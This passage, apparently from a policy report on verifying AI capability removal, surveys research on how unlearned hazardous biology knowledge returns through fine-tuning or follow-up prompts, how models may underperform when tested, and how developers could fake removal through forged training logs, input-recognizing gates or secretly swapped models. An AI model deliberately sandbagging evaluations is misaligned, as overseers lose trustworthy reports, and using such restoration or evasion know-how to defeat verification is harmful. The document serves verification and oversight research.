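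Sometimes a capability returns without any training. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) sent suppressed models one extra message asking them to reconsider their answers, without telling them whether they had been right. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights originally scored 66.9 percent on the biology test. Gradient ascent cut this to 25.0 percent, about the same as guessing, but the score rose to 41.5 percent when the model reconsidered. After suppression with another method that makes unwanted answers less likely, reconsidering raised the score from 25.4 to 52.8 percent.

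After representation misdirection, the model stayed at about 27 percent when asked to reconsider. Pan and Wang doubt that this shows deeper removal. When they told the model that an answer was wrong, it changed only 18 percent of its wrong answers, while the original model changed almost all of its own. The model may have become unresponsive on the subject without losing the knowledge. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, retraining restored much of the knowledge after the same kind of removal.

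### Adding what a model never learned

If the developer left a subject out of the original training, someone has to teach it to the model, because the model has no suppressed knowledge to revive.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of their training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

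The same experiments showed another advantage of filtering. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models learned no more about biological threats, but a leading suppression method quickly stopped working. A developer could therefore undo a declared removal by accident during a routine update, or do it on purpose and call it a routine update.

The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost only about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They also note that a different attack might work better. When they fine-tuned a model and then gave it a passage containing the answer, none of the safeguards they tested held.

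They expect data to be the harder obstacle. The team that created the test and its accompanying text collections reported spending more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for outsiders who download a model, but much weaker for the developer, whose filter has already separated out the text needed to restore the capability. Unless the developer deletes the rejected documents, it can use them as a training set.

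Rathi and Radford compared how well their medical filters and representation misdirection withstand fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. Among their largest models, the one filtered by discarding whole documents needed 1.5 times as much text as the one suppressed by representation misdirection. The one filtered by replacing individual medical tokens with blank markers needed 13 times as much.

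Before retraining, the suppressed model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. Once fine-tuning began, it improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. A low score right after removal is therefore a poor guide to how long the removal will last.

Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a percentage of the original training compute, to recover the capability, whichever removal method the researchers had used. The percentage fell most steeply for representation misdirection, so filtering's relative advantage grew with model size. A percentage measured on a small model may therefore overstate how hard it would be to restore a capability in a large one.

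### From a share of training to days

Shilov and colleagues provide enough detail to calculate how much training it took to restore a removed capability, as a share of the original training. They trained their Wikipedia model on 3.7 billion tokens. After removing biology, they fine-tuned it on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

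The percentages below count both kinds of text. The last column shows how long the same share would take on a cluster that completed the original training in 90 days, running at the same speed.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it | Share of original training | Time on the 90-day cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation misdirection | 13 million | 0.7% | 15 hours |
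| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million | 4.6% | 4.1 days |
| Leaving out biology and three related subjects | 92 million | 5.0% | 4.5 days |
| Deleting separable weights | 92 million | 5.0% | 4.5 days |

Biology made up about 3.7 percent of the original text, or roughly 137 million tokens. A model trained without biology and the related subjects needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up. The filtering had removed most of the biology the model would have learned, but restoring it took little training compared with starting over, because the model had already learned English and everything else in the encyclopedia.

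These percentages come from a very small model, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could do anything dangerous. Rathi and Radford also used small models, and so did Lee and colleagues. The results from models with 7 to 8 billion weights are more realistic, but those models are still far smaller than the most capable ones, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice. A skill such as carrying out a long cyberattack might be harder to restore than a set of facts, or easier if the model can rebuild it from ordinary programming skills.

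Even so, the time estimates suggest a problem for any removal rule. In the earlier example, a counterpart needed 30 days to notice restoration and 45 to respond, 75 in all. If the developer can use the whole cluster that trained the original model in 90 days, restoration would have to use at least 83 percent as much compute as the original training to take 75 days. None of the removal methods that Shilov and colleagues tested came close. Full retraining also limits the delay any method can achieve, since a developer that still had the data could train a new model with the capability in about 90 days.

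The developer may not be able to use the whole cluster. With a tenth of the chips, a 4.5-day restoration would take 45 days. The experiments also leave out the time needed to prepare the data and check the result.

The compute required to build a capability from scratch also needs careful definition. Das and Roy report that "full-parameter retraining" of Qwen3-8B would take about 18.5 hours on one GPU, which is far too short to train the model from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so the slightly smaller model that O'Brien and colleagues built needed about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A GPU like the one Das and Roy used could do less than a thousandth of that in 18.5 hours, even at full speed. A declaration that compared restoration with such a short retraining run would make the removal look far more durable than it was.

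### How progress lowers the cost

Restoration also gets cheaper as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers can get the same result a year later with about a sixth of the computation. If this applies to restoration, a cost of *C* today becomes, after *t* years:

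*C* ÷ 6^*t*.

A cost of 100 units halves roughly every four and a half months, falling to about 41 units after six months, 17 after a year and 3 after two years.

Suppose restoring a capability would take 90 days today, 15 more than the counterpart needs. If the developer is limited only by computation and keeps the same machines, that margin disappears after about 37 days. A year after the removal, restoration would take 15 days.

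This calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Progress in training generally helps just as much with restoring a particular capability. Fine-tuning might improve faster or more slowly.
- The sixfold pace continues smoothly. A single new technique could cut the cost overnight, or progress could stall.
- Computation accounts for the whole cost. If 60 of the 100 units are computation and 40 are data, and the data stays as expensive, the total falls to 50 after a year and about 42 after two.
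- The developer has no more chips than before, and they are no faster. Additional or better hardware would shorten the time further.

The assumption about data matters most for filtered models. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the computation cost perhaps $100. Cutting that to a sixth would hardly affect an outsider who had to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data, but a developer that had kept the data would not have that expense.

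A rule could set its threshold as a share of the computation needed to train the capability from scratch, but that would hide the decline in the computation needed to restore it. If better algorithms reduce both amounts at the same rate, a removal that meets a 5 percent threshold today will still meet it in two years, even though 5 percent of full training will then require only a thirty-sixth as much computation.

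A developer also doesn't need to restore a removed capability, however durable the removal was, once it can download another model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models whose weights anyone can download tended to trail the leading closed models by only six to twelve months.

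## How can a counterpart test that a capability is absent?

A counterpart can give a model the same kind of task hundreds of times, see it fail every time, and still not know whether the capability is gone. Repeated failure only puts an upper bound on the model's likely success rate under the conditions of the test. Examiners learn much more if they can switch off the safeguards, look inside the model and fine-tune it. Comparing it with a second model that never learned the subject helps too. Examiners would also want to check how the developer removed the capability, because they can't establish that from the finished model alone.

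No examiner can look at everything a model might do, whereas START's inspectors could see a missile's whole front section at once, even if covers hid the details.

### What a run of failures proves

One success shows that a model can do a task, provided the examiners rule out luck and leaked answers. A failure could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the examiners worded the request badly, allowed too little time or left a filter on.

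Suppose the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a success rate of 1 percent and 300 attempts, this comes to about 5 percent. After 300 straight failures, the examiners can therefore be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 1 percent. (A good approximation of this limit is 3 ÷ *n*.)

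A success rate of 1 percent is still a problem if someone can keep trying. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. Failed attempts matter little to an attacker when success is easy to recognize, as it is when a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't.

| Straight failures in the test | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
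|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

If each attempt takes ten hours, 6,000 attempts take 60,000 hours. Running 300 copies of the model at once would finish them in a little over eight days. That is feasible for a serious examination, but not for one that a company limits to a few hundred requests.

The attempts also have to be independent and varied. Examiners learn little about other programs from three hundred attempts at breaking into one. The limit on the success rate applies only to the wording, tools and time the examiners used, so better instructions might raise the rate to 20 percent without contradicting the earlier result.

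Multiple-choice tests can also miss a small amount of remaining knowledge. Suppose a model answers 25 percent of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, which is the score expected from guessing. Its long-run score could still be as high as about 27.7 percent. If the model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4. A score of 27.7 percent would therefore mean that it knows about 3.6 percent of the answers, or 36 of them, and whether they matter depends on what they are.

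A model may also underperform when tested. All 300 failures may then have the same cause, and the success rate in the test no longer sets an upper limit on the success rate in use. Showing that the capability is absent would then require evidence that depends less on the model's ordinary answers. One warning sign is a score far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, since a model can't reliably avoid the right answers without some information about which they are.

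### Four levels of access

How much examiners can find out depends on the access the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) group access into three grades in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. For a declared removal, it is more useful to distinguish four, because each relates to a different part of the developer's claim.

| What the examiners can do | What they can show | What they can miss |
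|---|---|---|
| Send requests to the model as customers get it | Whether users can easily get the capability | Anything behind a filter or a refusal |
| Send requests with tools supplied and safeguards off | Whether skillful requests bring out the capability | A capability that none of their requests brings out |
| Inspect the model's internals | Whether traces of the subject remain | Whether those traces are enough to do real work |
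| Fine-tune the model | Whether a little training brings the capability back | Whether the training revived the skill or taught it |

Examiners with only customer access can check that the capability is unavailable today, but not that the model lacks it. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide how much the model can do. Limits on how many requests a customer may send can also keep examiners from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful.

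At the next level, the developer switches off its filters and may supply a version of the model without refusal training. The examiners may also read the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether it is refusing or unable to do a task. But a version without refusal training has different weights from the declared model, so the examiners would need to know that the developer had applied the same removal to both.

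Even with every safeguard off, examiners can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behavior examiners find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

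Access to a model's internals makes some rare outputs easier to find. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Examiners would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If they can read the probabilities the model assigns to each next token, they can calculate the answer's probability instead. This works only if they already know the answer's wording.

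Developers have reasons to limit examiners' access. A model's output probabilities can reveal details of its size and design, and an examiner's notes on how to get around a filter would help an attacker who stole them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by letting examiners work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

The time examiners have also matters. Outside examiners had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a few days, examiners can run existing tests and try obvious tricks, but they can seldom build new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. They can use their time better if the developer tells them what it left out of the training data and how much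 unwanted material it thinks got past its filters.

### What prompts miss and fine-tuning finds

Che and colleagues measured how much the level of access matters. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and saved versions at several stages, for a total of 65 models. They then tried eleven ways to bring the knowledge back, five that changed only the request and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity. They tested the models on the multiple-choice biology exam from the studies described earlier, on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

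| Removal method | After removal | Best result from changing the request | Best result from changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Representation misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

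Representation rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and retained ability. An examiner who could only send the model requests would have seen a score of 28 percent, close to guessing, and might have certified that the capability was removed. Changing the model brought the score back to 66 percent, nearly the original level.

The fine-tuning was very light, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only tamper attack resistance held up well, but it had badly damaged the model, whose output was often not fluent.

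On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five request-based attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then tried its own unpublished requests, which most of the research team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models.

Fine-tuning is therefore useful even to a counterpart that worries only about what users can do. If a model still scores poorly after fine-tuning, clever requests probably won't do much better, although the five exceptions show this isn't guaranteed. Fine-tuning also took less computation than the best automated searches for effective requests. All 65 models were made from the same 8-billion-weight model, so the pattern could differ in larger models or for skills that a multiple-choice exam can't measure.

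Examiners who can only send requests can still learn more by following up on a model's first answers. In another experiment, Pan and Wang told suppressed models when an answer was wrong and barred them from choosing it again. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time. A version of Llama 3 suppressed with gradient ascent had done no better than guessing on its first answers, but was right 68 percent of the time on its second.

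The preceding conversation can also affect whether a capability appears. The Llama models recovered some biology knowledge after answering a series of unrelated questions, whatever type of questions they were. An examination that starts a fresh conversation for every question could miss this.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

A high score after fine-tuning may reflect revived knowledge or new learning. To separate the two, examiners can give the same training to a reference model, which resembles the original but never had the relevant data. An invented example shows how this works:

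| | Score before fine-tuning | Score after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the declared removal | 28% | 62% |
| Reference model | 33% | 38% |

The reference model gained 5 points, which is roughly what the training taught. The model with the declared removal gained 34, so about 29 of those points probably came from knowledge that the removal had left behind. It also started out below a model that had never seen the data, as the first column shows, which suggests that the developer had trained it to give bad answers.

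Yoon and colleagues want researchers to interpret every unlearning test this way. If the changed model has an ability that the reference model lacks, some influence of the data remains. If both models have the ability, that is not evidence that unlearning failed. TOFU, a widely used unlearning test, originally compared the probabilities that the changed model and a retrained one gave to right and wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model, which made this comparison impossible.

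Retraining one of the largest models just to have something to compare it with may be too expensive. Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute as long as researchers explain what it stands for. The substitute could be a smaller model trained without the data, or a copy of the original saved before the developer introduced the data. A developer that added the data during fine-tuning could repeat only that stage, leaving the data out.

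Each substitute has weaknesses. A copy saved early in training will be worse at most things, so a low score may have nothing to do with the missing data. A small model may be a poor guide to what a large one would learn from permitted text. The developer would also normally supply the substitute, and it has an interest in the outcome. If it secretly trained the substitute on some of the forbidden material, the substitute would do better on the test, and leftover knowledge in the model being verified would look normal.

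Comparison with a reference model also can't show whether a removal is good enough, because the reference model may have learned the dangerous skill from permitted text. A rule about dangerous capabilities would need a fixed limit on performance. The comparison would then help explain why a model is above or below that limit.

### Questions the developer has not seen

A developer can make a model fail a particular set of questions without removing the skill behind them. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) presents an extreme case using image-recognition models. A developer who is supposed to make a model forget certain pictures instead leaves the model unchanged and adds a gate that recognizes those exact pictures. When one arrives, the gate returns an answer the model gave for a similar picture it never trained on.

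On average, this deception passed 97.7 percent of the time when the checks covered only the model's answers. When the task was to forget a whole category, Zhou and colleagues retrained only the final layer and left the earlier layers, where the model had done most of its learning, unchanged. The model still passed the checks 97.0 percent of the time.

A new picture would have got past the gate. So a counterpart should write its own questions, keep them secret, and not take them from the data the developer used for the removal. Yoon and colleagues also recommend testing related skills. In their example of the unauthorized math solutions, examiners would set new kinds of math problems. If the removed capability is attacking software, examiners could use programs written after the removal, in several programming languages, and tasks in which finding a flaw is only one step.

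Such tests differ in purpose from the usual checks that a model is still useful. If the removal succeeded, the model should do badly on related tasks that depend on the forbidden skill and well on related tasks that don't. The hard part is deciding which tasks depend on the skill, especially in cybersecurity.

### Looking for change inside the model

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the insides of the original and changed models. Their method feeds both models the examples that the developer was supposed to remove, along with similar examples that it was supposed to keep. It then measures four things:

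- which internal units respond most strongly to each example
- how far the example's internal representation has moved
- whether the example still has the same neighbors, meaning the other examples that the model represents most similarly
- how closely the representation still resembles those of related examples

The method accepts the claim if at least two of the measures changed clearly more for the removed examples than for the kept ones. On average, it was right 98.9 percent of the time for whole categories and 94.9 percent for individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99 percent of the deceptive submissions.

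This comparison is good evidence that a developer changed the model, but weaker evidence that the capability is gone. A model altered with representation misdirection would probably pass, even though fine-tuning can undo much of the change. Examiners also need the original model for the comparison, so the developer can't delete it until the examiners have finished.

To test for deletion in a language model, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compare how much probability the original and changed models assign to the same text. A large drop on the removed material, with little change elsewhere, counts as evidence of deletion. A further difficulty is that none of the eleven unlearning methods they tested did well on all four criteria: providing this evidence, forgetting, keeping other abilities, and not revealing to outsiders which data the method removed.

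When evidence is missing, they train the model until the drop is large enough. They aim for a drop of 6 in log probability, which makes each token of the removed material about 400 times less likely on average. That may satisfy someone who asked a company to delete personal data, but a counterpart should be wary of evidence that a developer can produce by training for it directly.

The second part of the remedy is worse for a removal rule, because it keeps the original model running with the material still in it. In the system that Tiwary and colleagues put into service, the original model drafts every answer. The system then compares the draft's probability under the original and changed models and rejects drafts that seem to contain removed material. This may work well as a privacy tool, but a party that used it for a declared removal would only be filtering the original model's answers.

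### Why a finished model can't prove its history

Because tests of the finished model leave so much doubt, a counterpart might ask for proof that the removal procedure was carried out. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither the finished weights nor an ordinary training log can provide that proof.

Their argument starts from how training updates a model's weights. At each step, the training procedure computes a change for each example in a batch and applies the average. Different batches can have almost the same average, just as two groups of people can have the same average height. A developer could therefore reach nearly the same weights with or without a particular example. If so, nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the developer used that example, and a developer could declare an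 example "unlearned" without changing the model.

A dishonest developer can hide a forbidden example from a training log. The log records the weights before and after each step, together with the batch used, and a verifier repeats some steps to see whether the results match. The verifier allows a small error because different chips round numbers differently. The developer can therefore take the genuine log and replace each batch that contains the forbidden example with another that would have had almost the same effect, leaving the recorded weights unchanged.

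Thudi and colleagues showed that larger batches make this easier. Let *b* be the number of examples in a batch and σ² the amount by which the effects of single examples vary. The chance that a batch's average effect differs from the overall average by ε or more is at most:

σ² ÷ (*b*ε²).

With ten times as many examples in each batch, this upper limit falls to a tenth of its value, so randomly chosen batches become more alike. In an experiment with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the researchers found substitutes for batches of 1,000 examples with an error of about one millionth, mostly by trying random batches and keeping the best.

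They concluded that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, and that an outsider must be able to check that procedure.

The argument applies only partly to dangerous capabilities. Whether a developer used certain data is a fact about the past, and the weights may hold no record of it. But the weights do, in principle, determine whether a model can now break into a network, even if examiners can't yet read the answer from them. Proof that a procedure was followed is therefore supporting evidence that a capability is absent, and tests of the resulting model are still necessary.

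### How easy is it to fake a log?

Later work suggests that forged logs are easier to catch than Thudi and colleagues feared. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the error produced by honest repetition with the error from forged batches. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forged error was at least 10,000 times larger than the honest error in the two more precise number formats they tested, and about 100 times larger in the least precise one. A verifier who knew the usual size of the honest error would therefore have detected the forgery.

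Replacing a single example in a large batch was harder to detect, and the error was occasionally close to the honest level. But to hide that it had trained on a whole subject, a developer would have to replace many examples in many batches. Such forgeries are the easiest to detect, which favors the counterpart in a capability case.

Choosing the permitted error is still difficult. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who sets the limit by repeating steps on one type of chip. An honest developer who trained on another type could exceed that limit a hundredfold and appear to be cheating. Their largest network had fewer than 6 million weights, so the same margins may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

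*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports the more hopeful view with mathematical bounds showing that data able to imitate a removed training step are rare. The bounds cover one step at a time, so they do not rule out a developer disturbing one step and repairing the damage in a later one.

Other checks have fared worse. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted existing verification methods into two types and found ways for a dishonest company to pass both while keeping the information it was supposed to remove. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of the field, also warns that the honesty of companies offering unlearning is often in doubt.

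A counterpart can also test an unlearning procedure before anyone relies on it. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) train a model many times, each time including a random half of certain batches of data and then unlearning that half. An auditor examines each final model and guesses which batches it was trained on. An auditor who makes 20 guesses should get about 10 right by chance. Consistently doing better shows that the procedure leaves traces of the removed data.

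They convert the result into a minimum for ε, which measures how close a model is to a retrained one. An ε of 0.1 would be a strict standard. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small minimums. Methods without one, including gradient ascent, often exceeded 50, which guarantees practically nothing. A low minimum doesn't prove that a method works, because a better auditor might find traces that this one missed. The many repeated runs would also take too much computation for a very large model, so a counterpart would have to test the method on small models and hope that the result held for the large one.

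### Witnessed and logged removal

START required owners to destroy the old platforms of some missiles but gave the other side no way to check that they had. A rule for removing AI capabilities could avoid this gap by letting the counterpart watch the removal or by requiring a log of it that the counterpart could replay.

Many removals are short enough to replay in full. One stage of Das and Roy's method, for example, took minutes. For retraining from scratch, the counterpart would have to replay a random sample of steps, and the arithmetic is the same as for failed attempts. If a developer falsified 1 percent of the steps in a long log, replaying 300 of them would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one false step. The check works only if the counterpart picks the steps after receiving the log and can recognize a false step when replaying it.

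A log of this kind would establish which weights the developer started with, which method it used and which weights resulted. The counterpart could then look up how well that method had resisted fine-tuning in other tests. It could also repeat the removal on the original model with different settings, to see whether the developer had chosen unusually weak ones.

A developer that doesn't want to reveal its data or weights could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this method to unlearning and adds defenses against two known ways of choosing substitute batches. The developer could also run the removal in a sealed-off part of a chip that can certify which program it ran. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) explains that neither option is ready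 for large AI models, because the proofs are large and slow to produce and most of the sealed areas have too little memory.

Proof that a computation was run also doesn't show where the data came from. Thudi and colleagues note that a developer could first search for substitute batches of data, then run an honest, fully verified computation on them. The counterpart would therefore need separate records of the data's origin. They suggest that a regulator could bear the cost of such checks, since ordinary users could not.

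*TrustErase* (2026) proposes a larger role for an outside verification authority, which would train the model itself and give the companies that run it a set of secret components. When a company has to remove something, the authority compares the model's outputs or internal activity with what the correct removal should produce, and certifies the result if the difference is small enough. Few leading developers would let a regulator train their models. The companies also receive the full original set of components, so a company could presumably reverse the removal after the authority had certified it.

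Witnesses to a removal can confirm what the developer did to one set of weights, but they likewise cannot confirm whether the developer had copied those weights beforehand.

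## How can a counterpart know which model is running and whether the old one was kept?

A counterpart with enough access can confirm fairly reliably which model produced a given set of answers, but not that the developer has no other copy of the old model. In substitution, a developer could pass an examination with one model and then run a different one under the same name. In retention, it could run the approved model but keep the earlier weights on a disk. Substitution leaves evidence because a running model occupies chips and produces answers, which a stored file doesn't do.

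Most research on substitution concerns ordinary fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that charges customers for a large model and secretly answers with a cheaper one. Under a removal rule, the developer would instead want to keep examiners away from the more capable model, because that would be the forbidden one.

### A fingerprint of the weights

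A cryptographic hash is a short string, often 64 characters long, that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so a developer can safely share it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how a hash can show whether the model in use is the one that was examined. The examiners record the hash of the weights they test. Later they compute the hash of the weights on the machines that serve customers and compare the two. Computing the hash of a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take about 33 minutes at a reading speed of one gigabyte per second.

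Two different files are so unlikely to share a hash by accident that comparing hashes has practically no error rate. But a developer that computes the hash without supervision can submit the approved file's hash while its machines run a different file.

The comparison can also be too strict. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) to make a model cheaper to run, which changes its hash. Scher and Thiergart note that developers also often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which could show that the model in use differs only slightly from the one examiners tested. If a developer has declared a capability removed, even a slightly changed model would need a new test, since a few steps of fine-tuning can bring a capability back.

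### Chips that report what they have loaded

Hardware attestation takes the hashing out of the developer's hands. It relies on the kind of sealed-off chip area mentioned earlier, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the area's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Attestable Audits* and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describe the main steps:

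1. The machine starts the protected environment, and the hardware hashes the software that it loads there.
2. That software hashes the model's weights.
3. The chip signs a report of the hashes, using a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The counterpart checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the examination.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a system in which protected software runs a model only if its hash matches. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and to the model's test result. The software can also make the compressed version itself and record the hashes of both versions, which solves the problem of quantization.

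Until recently, this protection covered only models small enough for one GPU. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still called this the protection's central limitation. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described newer chips from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, that also encrypt the links between GPUs, so the protection can now cover a model spread over several GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 percent, and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

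Attestation works until someone extracts a chip's secret key. After that, a forged report looks genuine, so attestation has no error rate in the usual sense. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), NVIDIA did not claim that its protection would withstand sophisticated physical tampering, which is a serious gap when the inspected party owns the machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as good as the manufacturer's systems for vouching for its chips.

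A regulator checking a domestic company might accept these risks, but rival governments probably would not. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that anyone would trust a commercial chipmaker to resist its own government.

Even perfect attestation covers only the machines that the developer has enrolled. It can't rule out another machine, elsewhere, running the old model.

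### Re-running a sample of answers

A counterpart that can run the approved weights itself can repeat some of the developer's work and compare the results. But a model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. At each step, it scores every possible next token and then picks one partly by chance. Even with chance switched off, small rounding differences add up and can change the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different answers.

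Their method depends on the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. If the developer records the seed, the verifier can recreate the same choices. It feeds the request and the finished answer to its own copy of the model and works out which token the approved model should have picked at each position. The score for a position is:

(*s*₁ + *T* × *g*₁) − (*s*₂ + *T* × *g*₂).

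Here *s*₁ is the model's score for the expected token, *s*₂ is its score for the token that actually appeared, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the random numbers the seed gives to each. The temperature, *T*, sets how much the random numbers count. The gap is zero when the tokens match, as more than 98 percent did in honest runs. A different model produces more and larger gaps, which show up in an average over many tokens.

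Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, allowing false alarms 1 percent of the time. In the best case, they could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (a few paragraphs). Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the largest model, the standard score missed the smallest changes when honest answers came from several types of hardware.

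The developer does no extra computation, and the verifier can check an answer faster than the model wrote it, because the verifier processes all the tokens at once. But both sides must choose tokens in exactly the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of a popular program that skips the random draw when only one token is left to choose from. If the verifier's software makes that draw anyway, its random draws would no longer match the developer's for the rest of the answer.

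A customer who has the weights but not the seeds can set the temperature to zero, which removes chance. A dishonest company could then use the approved model only for requests at temperature zero.

Karvonen and colleagues did not compare a model before and after a capability removal, and those two versions could be harder to tell apart. A careful removal leaves most answers nearly unchanged, so a counterpart sampling everyday requests might be slow to detect a swap. It would do better to choose requests close to the removed subject.

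### Judging by the answers alone

A counterpart may get nothing from the developer except text sent through the public interface. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test for this situation, although the auditor still needs a copy of the claimed model. That copy measures how surprising it finds each token of an answer and compares this with the surprise it would expect from its own writing:

*z* = total excess surprise ÷ √(total variance).

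If the claimed model wrote the answer, *z* should usually be near zero. Honest companies use different settings, which shift all their answers together, so the auditor first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest company's settings would produce.

The table shows how often an audit caught a company that claimed to offer Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, but answered some requests with another model. An audit sent 200 requests resembling those of ordinary users. It cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Across 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent.

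| Model secretly used | Caught when it answered 10% of requests | Caught when it answered 25% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying for a removal rule. Doubling the audit to 400 requests didn't help at the 10 percent rate. The test did better with short answers and fixed settings, catching the same swap 42 percent of the time. But a model from just before a removal would probably resemble its replacement even more closely than one release resembles the next.

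Simpler tests do worse. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's text from that of its compressed version, but the programs were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that audits based only on output or style are often easy to defeat.

Model equality testing compares two sets of answers without needing the weights, so examiners could save answers from the original examination and compare them with later ones. In the experiments with *API-TAIL*, however, an adapted version of the test never caught a company that replaced 10 percent of its answers.

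Cai and colleagues also point out that a company can recognize likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Under a removal rule, a developer could send examiners to the edited model and favored customers to the old one. Disguising the audit as ordinary traffic would make this harder, but tests of the public interface can't reach a model that the developer uses only in-house.

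### Why nobody can prove deletion

An inspector who watches a developer delete the old weights learns only that one copy is gone. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) explains that no procedure can prove deletion using ordinary data alone, because anyone can copy that data. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) makes the same point about certificates, which can show at most that the holder deleted one copy, not that no others remain.

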